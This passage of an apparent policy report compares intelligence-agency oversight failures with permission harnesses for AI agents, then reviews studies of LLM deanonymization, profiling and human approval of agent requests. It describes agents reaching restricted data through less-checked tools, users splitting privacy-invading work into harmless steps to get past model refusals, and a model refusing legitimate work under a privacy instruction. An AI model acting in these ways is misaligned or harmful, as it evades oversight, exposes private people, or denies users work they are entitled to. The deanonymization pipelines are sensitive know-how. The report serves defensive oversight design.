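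The FBI's director ordered corrections in December 2019, and Justice Department lawyers continued to check applications. Across thirty of their accuracy reviews, the lawyers found material errors or omissions in two applications from 2019, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications*.

An AI agent that writes its own request for permission puts the reviewer in the same position as those Justice Department officials. Software could make unsupported statements rarer. The FBI's agents had to assemble the file of supporting sources by hand, but a harness can record everything an AI agent reads. It could then attach the source passage to each claim and reject any request that contains a claim without one.

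Omissions are harder to prevent. In the supplier check, the agent might report the previous company's debts but leave out a court ruling that blamed a customer for them. A second model could search the record for facts that weaken the request and show them to the reviewer, but it would miss anything the first agent never opened.

Renewals need their own check. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had not properly re-verified facts it carried over from the first Page application to the renewals. A harness could require an agent to reread its sources before asking for more time.

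### Exigent letters

A national security letter lets the FBI demand telephone records and certain other business records without a judge's approval, but a senior official must certify that the records are relevant to a national security investigation. From 2003 to 2006, one unit at FBI headquarters used a quicker method, the exigent letter, according to *FBI's use of Exigent Letters* (Caproni, 2010), testimony to Congress by the bureau's general counsel.

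The FBI unit sent telephone companies "exigent letters" stating that there was an emergency and that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas. The companies handed over records. The inspector general found that some requests involved no emergency and that many of the promised subpoenas did not exist. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), the supervisor who signed the first letter, in November 2002, called the letters "placeholders".

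A placeholder does little harm if the proper document follows, but the FBI kept the records even when it didn't. In 2006, officials signed "blanket" national security letters (NSLs) to cover records the FBI already had. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that an FBI lawyer asked for a copy of one that November, received four, and raised concerns about them. Some senior officials apparently didn't know about the practice. Willie Hulon, who ran the counterterrorism division from December 2004 to June 2006, said he had "assumed that we were using the NSL legal process".

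The inspector general uncovered the FBI's exigent letters because a 2005 law required a review of how the bureau used national security letters. The first report came out in March 2007, and others followed in 2008 and 2010, according to Criminal Justice Online's *Review of FBI use of Exigent Letters* (2010). The FBI stopped using exigent letters.

Although the bureau could have obtained many of the same records lawfully, skipping certification removed a safeguard against misuse. Certification required a senior official to confirm that the request belonged to a real investigation. Without it, an employee could obtain a stranger's call records without being asked why.

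The equivalent for an AI agent is reaching the same data through a tool with fewer checks. The furniture maker might require a reviewer's approval before an agent searches the purchasing mailbox, but have no such rule for its customer database, which holds copies of the same emails. An agent looking for late deliveries may use the database because it returns an answer. Software probably makes this failure more likely, since businesses often connect new tools and each may keep its own copy of the data. To prevent it, a developer would have to attach the rule to the emails themselves, so that any tool that returns them triggers the same check.

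The FBI unit could keep sending letters whether or not the promised subpoenas followed. Software is better at enforcing this kind of promise. A harness could grant emergency access for a day, then lock the records if the full request hasn't arrived. It could also refuse further emergency access until the user completes the earlier requests.

### A wider meaning for "relevant"

The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government ask the FISA Court for business records in terrorism and espionage investigations. Under a later amendment, the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an authorized investigation. From May 2006, the court let the NSA use this power to collect all the call records of certain telephone companies every day, though an ordinary reader might expect the law to cover something more like a suspect's telephone bill. The records listed numbers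 and call times but not what people said.

The government argued that terrorists were disguising their communications and that analysts could not know in advance which records would reveal a new contact. It said analysts therefore needed a complete archive, all of which was relevant. Judge Reggie Walton acknowledged in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) that nearly all the records concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating. He wrote that this alone would ordinarily be enough reason to refuse the government's request. The court had approved the collection because the government swore it was vital and because strict rules limited how the NSA could search the archive.

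This argument has no obvious limit, because any large database might contain some trace of a terrorist. The same reasoning could make everyone's bank records relevant. The court heard only from the government and kept its interpretation secret, so people whose records the NSA held could not object. Many judges renewed the program, roughly every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The public learned of the court's orders in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of them. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended this kind of bulk collection.

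An operator could stretch a permission tier in a similar way. The lowest tier in the illustrative scheme covers general public pages that serve the user's task. An operator might decide that a complete directory of local residents serves any future task about a neighbor, and let agents download it without approval. This would be easier than persuading a court, because an engineer could change the rule for every agent overnight by editing one line of a configuration file.

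After every update, outsiders could run a fixed set of sample requests to see which ones the system newly allows. Publishing each version of the rules would also help them notice changes, but it would be a weaker test because a model could begin to interpret "relevant" more broadly while the written rule stayed the same.

### The alert list

The court's main restriction on the telephone archive was that an analyst could search for a number only if specific facts supported a "reasonable articulable suspicion" that someone linked to certain terrorist groups was using it.

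Starting in May 2006, the NSA also automatically compared each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. On January 15, 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11 percent, met the standard.

The NSA explained that some staff thought the restriction covered only "archived" data, meaning records already in certain databases. Judge Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The agency decided where to store the records and when to archive them, so it could have avoided the rule whenever it liked. The FISA Court's March 2026 opinion on filters reportedly concerns a similar disagreement.

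The NSA had also misdescribed the process to the court. In August 2006 it reported that the list contained 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number met the standard. It repeated much the same description in each later report until December 2008. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. According to the agency, the reviewers had understood the report's terms differently, and no single person understood the whole system.

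The U.S. government (2009) told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that Justice Department lawyers discussed the alert list with NSA staff at a briefing on January 9, 2009, and followed up the same day. Six days later, the court received notice that the list included unapproved numbers. It asked the government to name everyone in the executive branch who had known this (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009).

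More violations came from other parts of the system. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the archive for 2,373 foreign numbers without realizing they were using it. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched for five more unapproved numbers. Two others searched for 280, apparently with the new version installed. In February 2009 an internal review found a second automated tool that had been using unapproved numbers since May 2006.

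On March 2, 2009, the court let the NSA keep collecting records but barred its analysts from searching them for intelligence without case-by-case permission, except when someone's life was in imminent danger. It also demanded sworn evidence that the agency had tested its technical fixes. The court had good reason to demand this because, in a separate matter, a filter meant to block excess collection had not worked at one site since the site opened in July 2008, and the NSA did not establish this until January 2009.

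Software caused much of this failure, so designers of software permission systems should expect similar failures. A personal assistant might scan each incoming email for names on a watchlist, while the harness requires approval only when the model calls a search tool. The developer may not think of the scan as a search, much as some NSA staff thought the court's restriction did not cover incoming records.

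But an auditor can test software directly instead of relying on a description. The auditor could put an email from an invented person in a mailbox, then see whether any part of the system reports that person's name without approval. Repeating the test after each update would catch an installed filter that did not work. The auditor would need access to the running system, which an operator may be reluctant to give.

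### MI5's forgotten copies

British law requires intelligence agencies to limit how many copies they make of intercepted material and to destroy every copy when they no longer need it. Ministers rely on these safeguards when they issue warrants. MI5, the domestic security service, kept some of its material in a computer system known in public documents as the "technology environment".

Fulford (2019) explains the main problem in *Applications for approval of warrants by the Home Office*, a decision he made as Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Analysts could copy data to shared folders for further work, and some software did so automatically. MI5's automatic deletion missed some of these copies. Fulford's office, IPCO, also found that MI5 controlled copying inconsistently. An internal MI5 paper compared much of the system to the "wild west".

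The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023) found serious failings from late 2014. MI5 accepted that it should have told the oversight body in 2016, but did not brief the commissioner until February 27, 2019. Ministers had kept issuing warrants, believing that the safeguards worked. The tribunal held that some warrants issued between late 2014 and April 5, 2019 were unlawful.

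MI5's managers had known for years that something was wrong. They rated legal compliance red in their risk register, and the Home Office first told the Home Secretary about this in December 2016. A Home Office official later explained that he had taken the rating to mean a possible future failure. The tribunal found that the department had not asked enough questions. In October 2018, MI5 told the Home Office that the rating had already fallen to amber and that it no longer needed to brief the commissioner. The same month, MI5's executive board learned that the system was not handling data legally.

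The tribunal quoted a Canadian judge, Justice Gleeson, who had criticized Canada's intelligence service for labeling illegal activity a "high legal risk". Officials can weigh a risk against the benefits of an operation and decide to accept it, but they are not allowed to decide to break the law.

The UK government's *Compliance Improvement Review* (2021), by the former senior civil servant Sir Martin Donnelly, found no attempt to hide information. It found that the number of users grew quickly and that MI5's leaders never made checking the systems a priority. The review made 14 recommendations, including compulsory training and a seat on the management board for MI5's legal director. MI5 expanded automatic deletion and cleared out old data. In October 2019 inspectors judged the system fit for purpose, although much of the deletion work remained.

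The tribunal refused to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data. It said sorting lawful from unlawful warrants after several years would be impractical, that MI5 had kept only a small proportion of the material too long, and that destroying everything would damage national security. The government's defense, recorded on the parliamentary debate website Parallel Parliament (2023), was that MI5 had obtained all the data in good faith. The tribunal's reasons are plausible, but they show how hard it is to enforce a deletion rule once copies have spread.

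AI agents are likely to have this problem unless developers design systems to prevent it. A single web page may end up in the model's input, a log, a cache, a backup and a message to another agent. In the illustrative scheme, the harness deletes the agent's findings 90 days after the decision. But if the agent has written "avoid this director, who left debts" in its long-term memory, that judgment will remain after the evidence for it has been deleted.

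An older British law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, counted an extract or summary as a copy only if its text identified it as the product of an interception. An agent's paraphrase usually carries no such label, so a similar rule could miss it. A harness could give each source an expiry date and apply that date to anything the model writes after reading it. This would make forgotten copies rarer than they were at MI5, where users were responsible for deleting some data. It would also delete some harmless notes, because the harness can't easily tell which sentence came from which page.

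### NSA staff who looked up people they knew

Confusing rules do not explain all misuse. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) listed 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people with lawful access to surveillance systems deliberately used them without the valid intelligence purpose they needed. At least eight of the cases involved a spouse, partner or former partner.

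One employee intercepted the calls of nine foreign women between about 1998 and 2003. Another searched for his girlfriend's telephone number in 2004 "out of curiosity". The system blocked his search for his own home number because it belonged to a U.S. person, but it showed him his girlfriend's call records because she was a foreigner. A member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to his former girlfriend on his first day of access and said he had wanted to practice.

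| How the case came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| Review of search logs | 4 |
| The person's own admission or a polygraph test | 5 |
| A woman's suspicion that an employee was listening to her calls | 1 |
| The person's agency or an NSA oversight office, by a method the letter does not specify | 2 |

Log reviews uncovered four cases, all involving searches of existing data. They exposed at least one of these, the search for the former girlfriend, within four days. Log reviews are not credited with finding any of the employees who set up new telephone interceptions. The curious employee's search went undetected for seven years, until he reported it before a polygraph test.

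The letter describes punishments but no changes to the systems. Seven of the 12 people resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. The others received penalties such as a reprimand, a loss of rank or a loss of access.

A jealous employee could ask a company's AI agent for a "background check" on a former girlfriend and receive a finished report without learning how any of the databases work. Software therefore makes this kind of misuse easier. It could also make the misuse easier to catch, since a harness can record every search and flag a request about someone in the user's personal contacts. However, that check would require the company to examine its employees' private relationships.

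The NSA learned of some misuse through polygraph tests, which few companies would give their staff. Consumer products have a more basic problem, because their users have no official purpose to violate and looking up an acquaintance may be what the product is for. Reviewers checking the logs would find nothing wrong unless the operator had first decided which searches to forbid.

### Whether the agencies caught their own mistakes

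Defenders of these systems can point out that officials found and corrected many of the errors themselves. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal made a similar argument about MI5, noting that the commissioner sent inspectors within weeks of learning about the problem, warned that he might stop approving warrants, and kept checking until MI5 fixed its system. Liberty and Privacy International, the campaign groups that brought the case, replied that the commissioner had depended on MI5 to report its own failures. The tribunal answered that MI5 had broken its legal duty to report, but that this did not make the law itself inadequate.

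The discoverers and delays in all six cases give a mixed answer.

| Failure | Who discovered it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Page applications | Justice Department inspector general | 3 years |
| Exigent letters | Justice Department inspector general, in a review Congress required | 4 years |
| Broad reading of "relevant" | The public, through a leak | 7 years |
| NSA alert list | Justice Department lawyers | Almost 3 years |
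| NSA's second automated tool | The NSA, after the alert list came to light | Almost 3 years |
| MI5's copies | MI5 staff, who knew for years before the agency told the commissioner | 4 years until disclosure |
| Individual misuse at the NSA | Log reviewers, the staff themselves and others | 4 days to 7 years, where the letter gives dates |

The defense is partly right, because government bodies did find most of these problems. But the office that made the mistake seldom found and promptly reported it. A discussion at a briefing exposed the alert list, and a review of a related power exposed the exigent letters. MI5's case is the least encouraging because outside inspectors had examined its storage and deletion of intercepted material in 2013 and 2014, and the second inspection concluded that compliance was good.

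The agencies generally corrected errors better than they detected them. The FISA Court and the British commissioner both acted within about two months of learning the facts. An outside auditor of AI agents would need similar power to suspend access, and also the ability to inspect the systems without waiting for the operator to report a problem.

### Why the known cases give no failure rate

Testimony to senators in 2013 put deliberate misuse at the NSA at "essentially, one per year". News Sniffer's *NSA employee spied on nine women without detection, internal file shows* reports this figure and raises the possibility that managers never discovered many other cases. The 12 known cases would imply 24 in total if the agency found half of all misuse, or 240 if it found one in 20. The number of known cases is not enough to tell which total is closer. Calculating a rate of misuse would also require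 the total number of searches by the people who could have misused the systems.

Sampling avoids some of this problem, but the result depends on what the auditor counts. *Justice Department IG Releases Audit of FISA Procedures* (Klehm and Kurup, 2021) describes a pool of more than 7,000 FISA applications. The Hill's *Report finds ‘significant lapse’ in FBI’s management of surveillance warrants* says that 183 supporting files in that pool, less than 3 percent, were missing or incomplete. Yet in the smaller sample, all 25 files that the inspector general could examine closely showed apparent errors or weak support. Neither figure measures how often FBI agents left out facts that would have helped the target.

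Counting cases also gives very different failures equal weight. The NSA employee who looked up his girlfriend would count once, and so would the interpretation that allowed the agency to collect the whole country's call records.

An operator of AI agents could estimate how many violations its reviewers miss by planting fake ones in the logs. If reviewers caught 30 of 100 planted violations and 12 real ones, the total number of real violations might be about 40 (12 ÷ 0.3). This assumes that real violations are as easy to spot as fake ones, but people who misuse a system usually try to hide it, so the true number would probably be higher.

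## Experiments on inference: what public data reveals when combined

In the illustrative scheme, an agent may read general public pages without approval and needs a reviewer only when it starts to research a named person. This assumes that public pages reveal little until someone looks up a name. Recent experiments show that models can often work out a person's name from harmless details.

### How harmless facts single someone out

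Aggregation means combining individually harmless facts into something revealing. Suppose a person writes about their depression on a forum under an invented name. Over two years of posts, they also mention their city, their job teaching music at a secondary school, their childhood in Ireland and their twins. The shares in this table are made up but plausible.

| Fact | Share of the remaining people it fits | People left |
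|---|---|---|
| Adult living in the city | | 400,000 |
| Teaches at a secondary school | 1 in 100 | 4,000 |
| Teaches music | 1 in 20 | 200 |
| Grew up in Ireland | 1 in 50 | 4 |
| Has twins | 1 in 40 | 0.1 |

The last figure means there is only about a 10 percent chance that anyone else in the city fits the description. Yet about 8,000 adults there grew up in Ireland and 10,000 have twins, so neither fact alone identifies the writer. An agent could find the writer's name by comparing a school's staff page with a local news story about the twins.

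The calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated. If a local school recruited its music teachers in Ireland, more than four people would remain after the fourth step.

Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, estimated in 2000 that just three facts, ZIP code, birth date and gender, are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans. A ZIP code might have 8,000 residents, but there are about 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birthday, age and gender, so most residents share theirs with no one else in the ZIP code.

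### From anonymous posts to a name

By 2023, researchers had shown that language models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. For example, a writer who complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lived in Melbourne. Newer experiments test whether a model can also identify the writer by name.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and it usually gave no answer for the rest. It therefore found 67 percent of the users (its recall), and 90 percent of its answers were right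 (its precision). Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

The researchers also tested a method that works on whole databases. Given a LinkedIn profile, it searches about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the same person. A model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner. Software then picks the 100 summaries most similar to the profile, a second model chooses the best match, and a third gives that match a confidence score. After the researchers discarded enough weak matches that 99 percent of the remaining ones were right, the method still found 45 percent of 987 people, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method.

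People were only somewhat harder to identify in a larger pool of accounts. At 90 percent precision, the method identified 68 percent of people among 1,000 accounts and 55 percent among 89,000. The amount someone had written mattered much more. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users across movie forums using only their opinions about films. They matched 3 percent of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had discussed ten or more.

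People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are probably less careful than people with something to hide, so these recall figures are likely too high for the average anonymous writer. Precision can also fall sharply when most of the people an attacker looks for are not in the database. Suppose an attacker searches for 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the database. The method correctly identifies 50 of the 100 and confuses three with someone else. If it also wrongly matches 2 percent of the other 9,900 to someone, that adds 198 wrong answers, and only 50 of its 251 answers are right.

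An attacker can avoid many of these mistakes by accepting only the strongest matches. When only one search in 10,000 had a true match, a version of the method could still keep 90 percent precision, but it found only about 9 percent of the true matches. A careless user might accept weaker matches too, which would harm the strangers who were wrongly identified.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 artificial interviews with the names removed. The interviews were based on public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities. The best five of 15 model setups each identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. For six of the setups, answers the model marked as high-confidence were right 89 to 97 percent of the time, so a user could tell which answers to trust.

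The people in this test had sought publicity, which makes them easier to find. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and confirmed only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. That rate is probably closer to the risk for an ordinary professional, although Wen and Li used a smaller model and counted only matches that passed several rounds of checking.

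Removing names did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li used standard software to mask names, places and organizations in a sample of 143 artificial interviews in which at least one setup had already identified the person. After masking, at least one setup still identified the person in 85 percent of them. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and the years it lasted.

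### From a name to a profile

A name can also be the starting point, as in the neighbor example. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that takes a person's name and workplace and searches for everything else. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had consented. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found an average of 96 facts per person, 93 percent of them accurate, for less than $3. Human experts found 15 facts, all accurate, in about 18 minutes. The agent took slightly longer than the experts with Gemini, but only about five minutes with GPT-4o.

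Computer scientists leave an unusually large public record, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds. The volunteers checked the results and confirmed 92 percent of the facts.

The agent worked out one participant's weekly commute, the location of their family home and roughly how wealthy they were from public social media posts, none of which revealed much on its own. The participant posted from cafes near an office in one city on weekdays and from another city on weekends, and regularly reviewed expensive restaurants. A burglar would find these inferences more useful than an email address.

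Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who rated this kind of combined inference as more invasive than individual facts but disagreed widely about whether looking through someone's public information is an invasion at all. A fixed ranking based on whether a page is public would therefore miss much of what people object to.

### Identification that nobody requested

A tier for research on a named person works only if someone recognizes that the research has begun. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models identify people while doing another task. They gave a model two small tables, one without names. Exactly one person appeared in both. In one case the user asked whether customers who write more product reviews also spend more, which a model can answer without working out who wrote which review.

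Claude 4.5 nevertheless identified the person in 77 percent of these harmless tasks, compared with 40 percent for o4-mini and 13 percent for GPT-5. Each table had only ten rows, so the match was much easier to spot than it would be in a real company's records. The large gap between models suggests that a model can analyze data without identifying the people in it.

An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's rate to 7 percent, while its score for completing the task fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked it to find a specific customer, Claude almost never made the match under the same instruction, but its task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also refused legitimate work. Fraud investigators, for example, sometimes have a good reason to compare two sets of records.

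### How the law treats combined data

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered 127 days of a robbery suspect's cell phone location records, which investigators had obtained from wireless companies without a warrant. Earlier rulings generally gave people no Fourth Amendment protection for records they had shared with a business. The Court made an exception because these records gave "an intimate window into a person's life" (quoted by the National Constitution Center). Four months of such records can reveal someone's doctor, religion and relationships, even though a single record only places a phone near one tower.

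Justia's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) notes that the ruling did not address ordinary security cameras or collection for foreign affairs and national security. The ruling therefore left most of the intelligence rules unchanged.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 meters of a credit union, then narrowed the list in stages until they obtained three people's names. An agent can similarly start with a forum post and end with a name. The Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. The vote was 6–3, and the ruling does not ban police from getting such data, according to Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*.

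*Carpenter* supports the idea that a collection can deserve more protection than its parts. But *Chatrie* makes it harder to justify setting a safe amount of data, because the Court refused to treat a short period of tracking as harmless. Neither ruling would restrict a furniture maker's AI agent, since the Fourth Amendment limits only the government.

Agencies can also buy data that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. A panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence studied these purchases in a report dated January 2022, which the government released in 2023. The panel found that the agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting, what types, or what they were doing with it, according to Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*. The panel warned that such data could be misused to "pry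 into private lives" and "ruin reputations", CBS News reported. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said in an interview quoted in The Record that the agency would keep some of this material "in a safe" if it had collected it by traditional methods.

The panel did not want a ban, saying the agencies "cannot willingly blind" themselves to information that anyone else can buy (The Washington Times, 2023). In 2024, the Director's office adopted a policy framework that requires agencies to identify sensitive purchased data and protect it more carefully. In the accompanying statement, ODNI (2024) acknowledged that data often seen as "not especially sensitive on its own" can raise serious privacy concerns when combined. Analysis by language models makes that concern more pressing. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warns that access to commercial models gives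 the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans.

Britain's lighter approval process for datasets with a low expectation of privacy, by contrast, treats each dataset separately. To decide whether one qualifies, an agency considers factors such as the nature of the data, whether people made it public themselves and how widely known it is. A list of school staff and an archive of local news might each qualify, even though together they would identify the forum writer. An AI agent that graded web pages one at a time would make the same mistake.

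### Whether acquiring a model collects the data in it

Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it about real people. It is unclear whether an intelligence agency that acquires a model has also collected information about those people. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) answers this question differently for different stages.

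| What the agency does | How the guidance treats it |
|---|---|
| Acquires a trained model | Generally not collection of the training data, but this depends on whether the agency can access the original data and has the authority and intent to do so |
| Trains the model further on data it has collected | The usual rules for that data apply, possibly including the rules on queries each time someone prompts the model |
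| Prompts the model and gets information it did not already hold | Presumed to be collection if someone copies, saves, adds to or uses the answer |

In *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 law journal article, Feldman agrees with the first answer but criticizes the second. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model and leaves no stored copy of each document. If an agency trains a model on a million intelligence reports and must later delete one, nobody can reliably remove that report's influence without retraining, so the agency might have to discard the model. The agency also can't share less of a model the way it could share a shorter report.

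As a result, Feldman thinks cautious agencies will probably buy commercial models they can't inspect instead of adapting their own. They might also connect a model to a separate database, which fits the old rules better but may perform worse. Feldman would exempt models that pass tests for memorized data and filter personal information from their answers. The rules would then depend mainly on what users can get out of a model.

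This approach has practical advantages. An agency usually can't see a commercial model's training data, so a rule about that data would be hard to follow. Also, most of the harm comes when someone asks about a person and acts on the answer.

A model can reveal people's identities without storing records about them. When Wen and Li switched off web search, three models that anyone can download and run still identified 15 to 28 percent of the people in the interviews. Many of those people were unusually public, and private individuals would probably be harder to identify. But being identified affects a person in much the same way whether the model stored a record or learned a pattern.

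Feldman's point about deletion also supports controlling acquisition, because if nobody can remove a report from a model later, the only good time to exclude it is before training. Someone must also enforce rules on use for as long as the model exists. The NSA's telephone archive depended on such rules, and analysts and automated tools broke them for almost three years before the court found out.

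It seems better to regulate both, at different points. A developer can choose which personal data to exclude from training, while an operator that buys a finished model can control only its prompts and answers. The illustrative scheme treats information as collected when the harness passes it to the model, which misses anything the model learned in training. The scheme should also count a fact about a named person as collected when the model first writes it down.

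### Remedies for agents

One way to close the scheme's most obvious gap is to set the tier by purpose and target instead of by whether a page is public. Questions about restaurants and tax rules would stay in the lowest tier, but any attempt to learn about an individual would need approval, even if the agent didn't yet know the person's name. A request to "find out who wrote these posts" would then get the same review as a search for the writer by name.

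A check based on stated purpose would miss identification that happens during a harmless task, since neither the user nor the agent would state it as a purpose. It would also miss a user who divides the work into steps that each look harmless. Chen and colleagues told four models to refuse privacy-invading tasks, but when their agent sent separate requests to rate a search result, extract facts or update notes, the models refused almost none of them. Ko and colleagues' instructions worked, but on a model that could see the whole task. A permission check therefore needs the history of the task as well as the latest request.

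Another option is to limit how many sources an agent may combine about one person. This would be easy to enforce because the harness could count sources without judging anyone's intentions. However, a single source can be enough, since the commute, the family home and the estimate of wealth all came from one social media account. Users could also get around the limit by splitting the work among several agents. The limit would also obstruct useful work such as the supplier check, which needed several sources to distinguish the director from an older person with the same name.

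Counting the people who still fit the description would be a better measure than counting sources. In the forum example, the harness could stop the agent when 200 candidates remained, before it used the facts about Ireland and the twins. But someone would have to estimate how common each fact is, and a model that did not know about the Irish recruits could be very wrong. The harness would also need to stop the agent from reading the next page, which might contain the name.

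A third approach is to pause the agent for review when its work starts to form a profile of someone. A second model could check the agent's notes and search results for signs that they single out one person or combine details about someone's home, routine, health or finances. This would catch some tasks that began innocently. If an operator handled 10,000 tasks a day and the second model flagged 3 percent of them, reviews of ten minutes each would take 50 hours. Nine people could do that, compared with the 834 needed to review every request in the supplier check at the same pace.

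The review might come too late to prevent the intrusion. In Wen and Li's tests, once a page naming the person appeared in the search results, the model identified them 91 percent of the time. Checking only the final answer would be worse. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right name, but its searches returned that name in 62 percent of interviews. The search log would still contain the name, and so might the model's working notes. Wen and Li recommend auditing what an agent retrieves as well as its answers, but they did not test a monitor that interrupts the search, so the error rate of such a monitor is unknown.

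None of these remedies would stop someone who runs an agent outside the scheme. Two of the five most accurate setups in Wen and Li's tests used models that anyone can download, and a user with the right hardware could run them without a harness that checks permissions. A website can still make data harder to collect by limiting bulk downloads, and a school can leave surnames out of its newsletter. These measures protect people no matter who runs the agent, but they can't remove copies that already exist.

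## Studies of approval prompts and automatic permission checks

Pausing an agent for review helps only if the reviewer can tell a bad request from a good one. Usage data from 2025 and 2026 show how often people accept an agent's requests, and experiments show how often they accept bad ones.

### How often people approve

The 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is slightly higher than the earlier figure of 93 percent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts either figure is based on.

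According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

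The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study's text. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from people who never wanted the prompts and eventually found the setting. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust.

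Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. This can lead to damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do. Some reports involved both problems.

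### Why the approval rate says little about the reviewer

A careful reviewer may approve nearly everything. Suppose 1 request in 200 is improper and the reviewer catches 60 percent of those. Out of 10,000 requests, 50 are improper, and the reviewer refuses 30 and misses 20. If the reviewer refuses nothing else, the approval rate is 99.7 percent, only 0.3 percentage points below that of someone who approves everything without reading.

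To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic checker does better. Still, the testers caught so few dangerous commands that even a much more careful group would miss many.

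An operator could send reviewers only the riskier requests. In the table below, a filter picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 requests, including 45 of the 50 improper ones. The other five improper requests go through without review.

| What people review | Share they catch | Improper requests caught | Improper requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| All 10,000 | 13.6% | 7 | 43 |
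| The riskiest 1,000 | 60% | 27 | 23 |
| The riskiest 1,000 | 80% | 36 | 14 |

If reviewers are no more attentive than before, slightly more improper requests get through with the filter, because its misses add to theirs. To match the result without the filter, reviewers would have to catch two-thirds of the improper requests they see. That seems achievable, since they would have far more time for each request. Reviewing 10,000 requests for two minutes each takes 333 hours, while reviewing 1,000 for ten minutes each takes 167.

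### What the prompt shows

Reviewers also make mistakes because prompts leave out information they need. For example, a user might ask an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a reviewer who sees only those could approve the request.

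*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on cases like this. Each of the 80 volunteers saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about improper requests.

| What the prompt showed | Improper requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
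| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of the summary sentence is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval runs from 20 points fewer improper approvals to 4 points more. The sentence made no difference in cases that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 improper requests with or without it.

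Improper requests would be much rarer in ordinary use. If 1 in 200 requests were improper, reviewers who behaved like those in the last row would catch 38 of the 50 improper requests in 10,000, but would also refuse about 1,400 proper ones. They would probably become less suspicious as they saw more harmless requests, and would then refuse fewer proper requests but also catch fewer improper ones.

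In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a personal assistant agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks.

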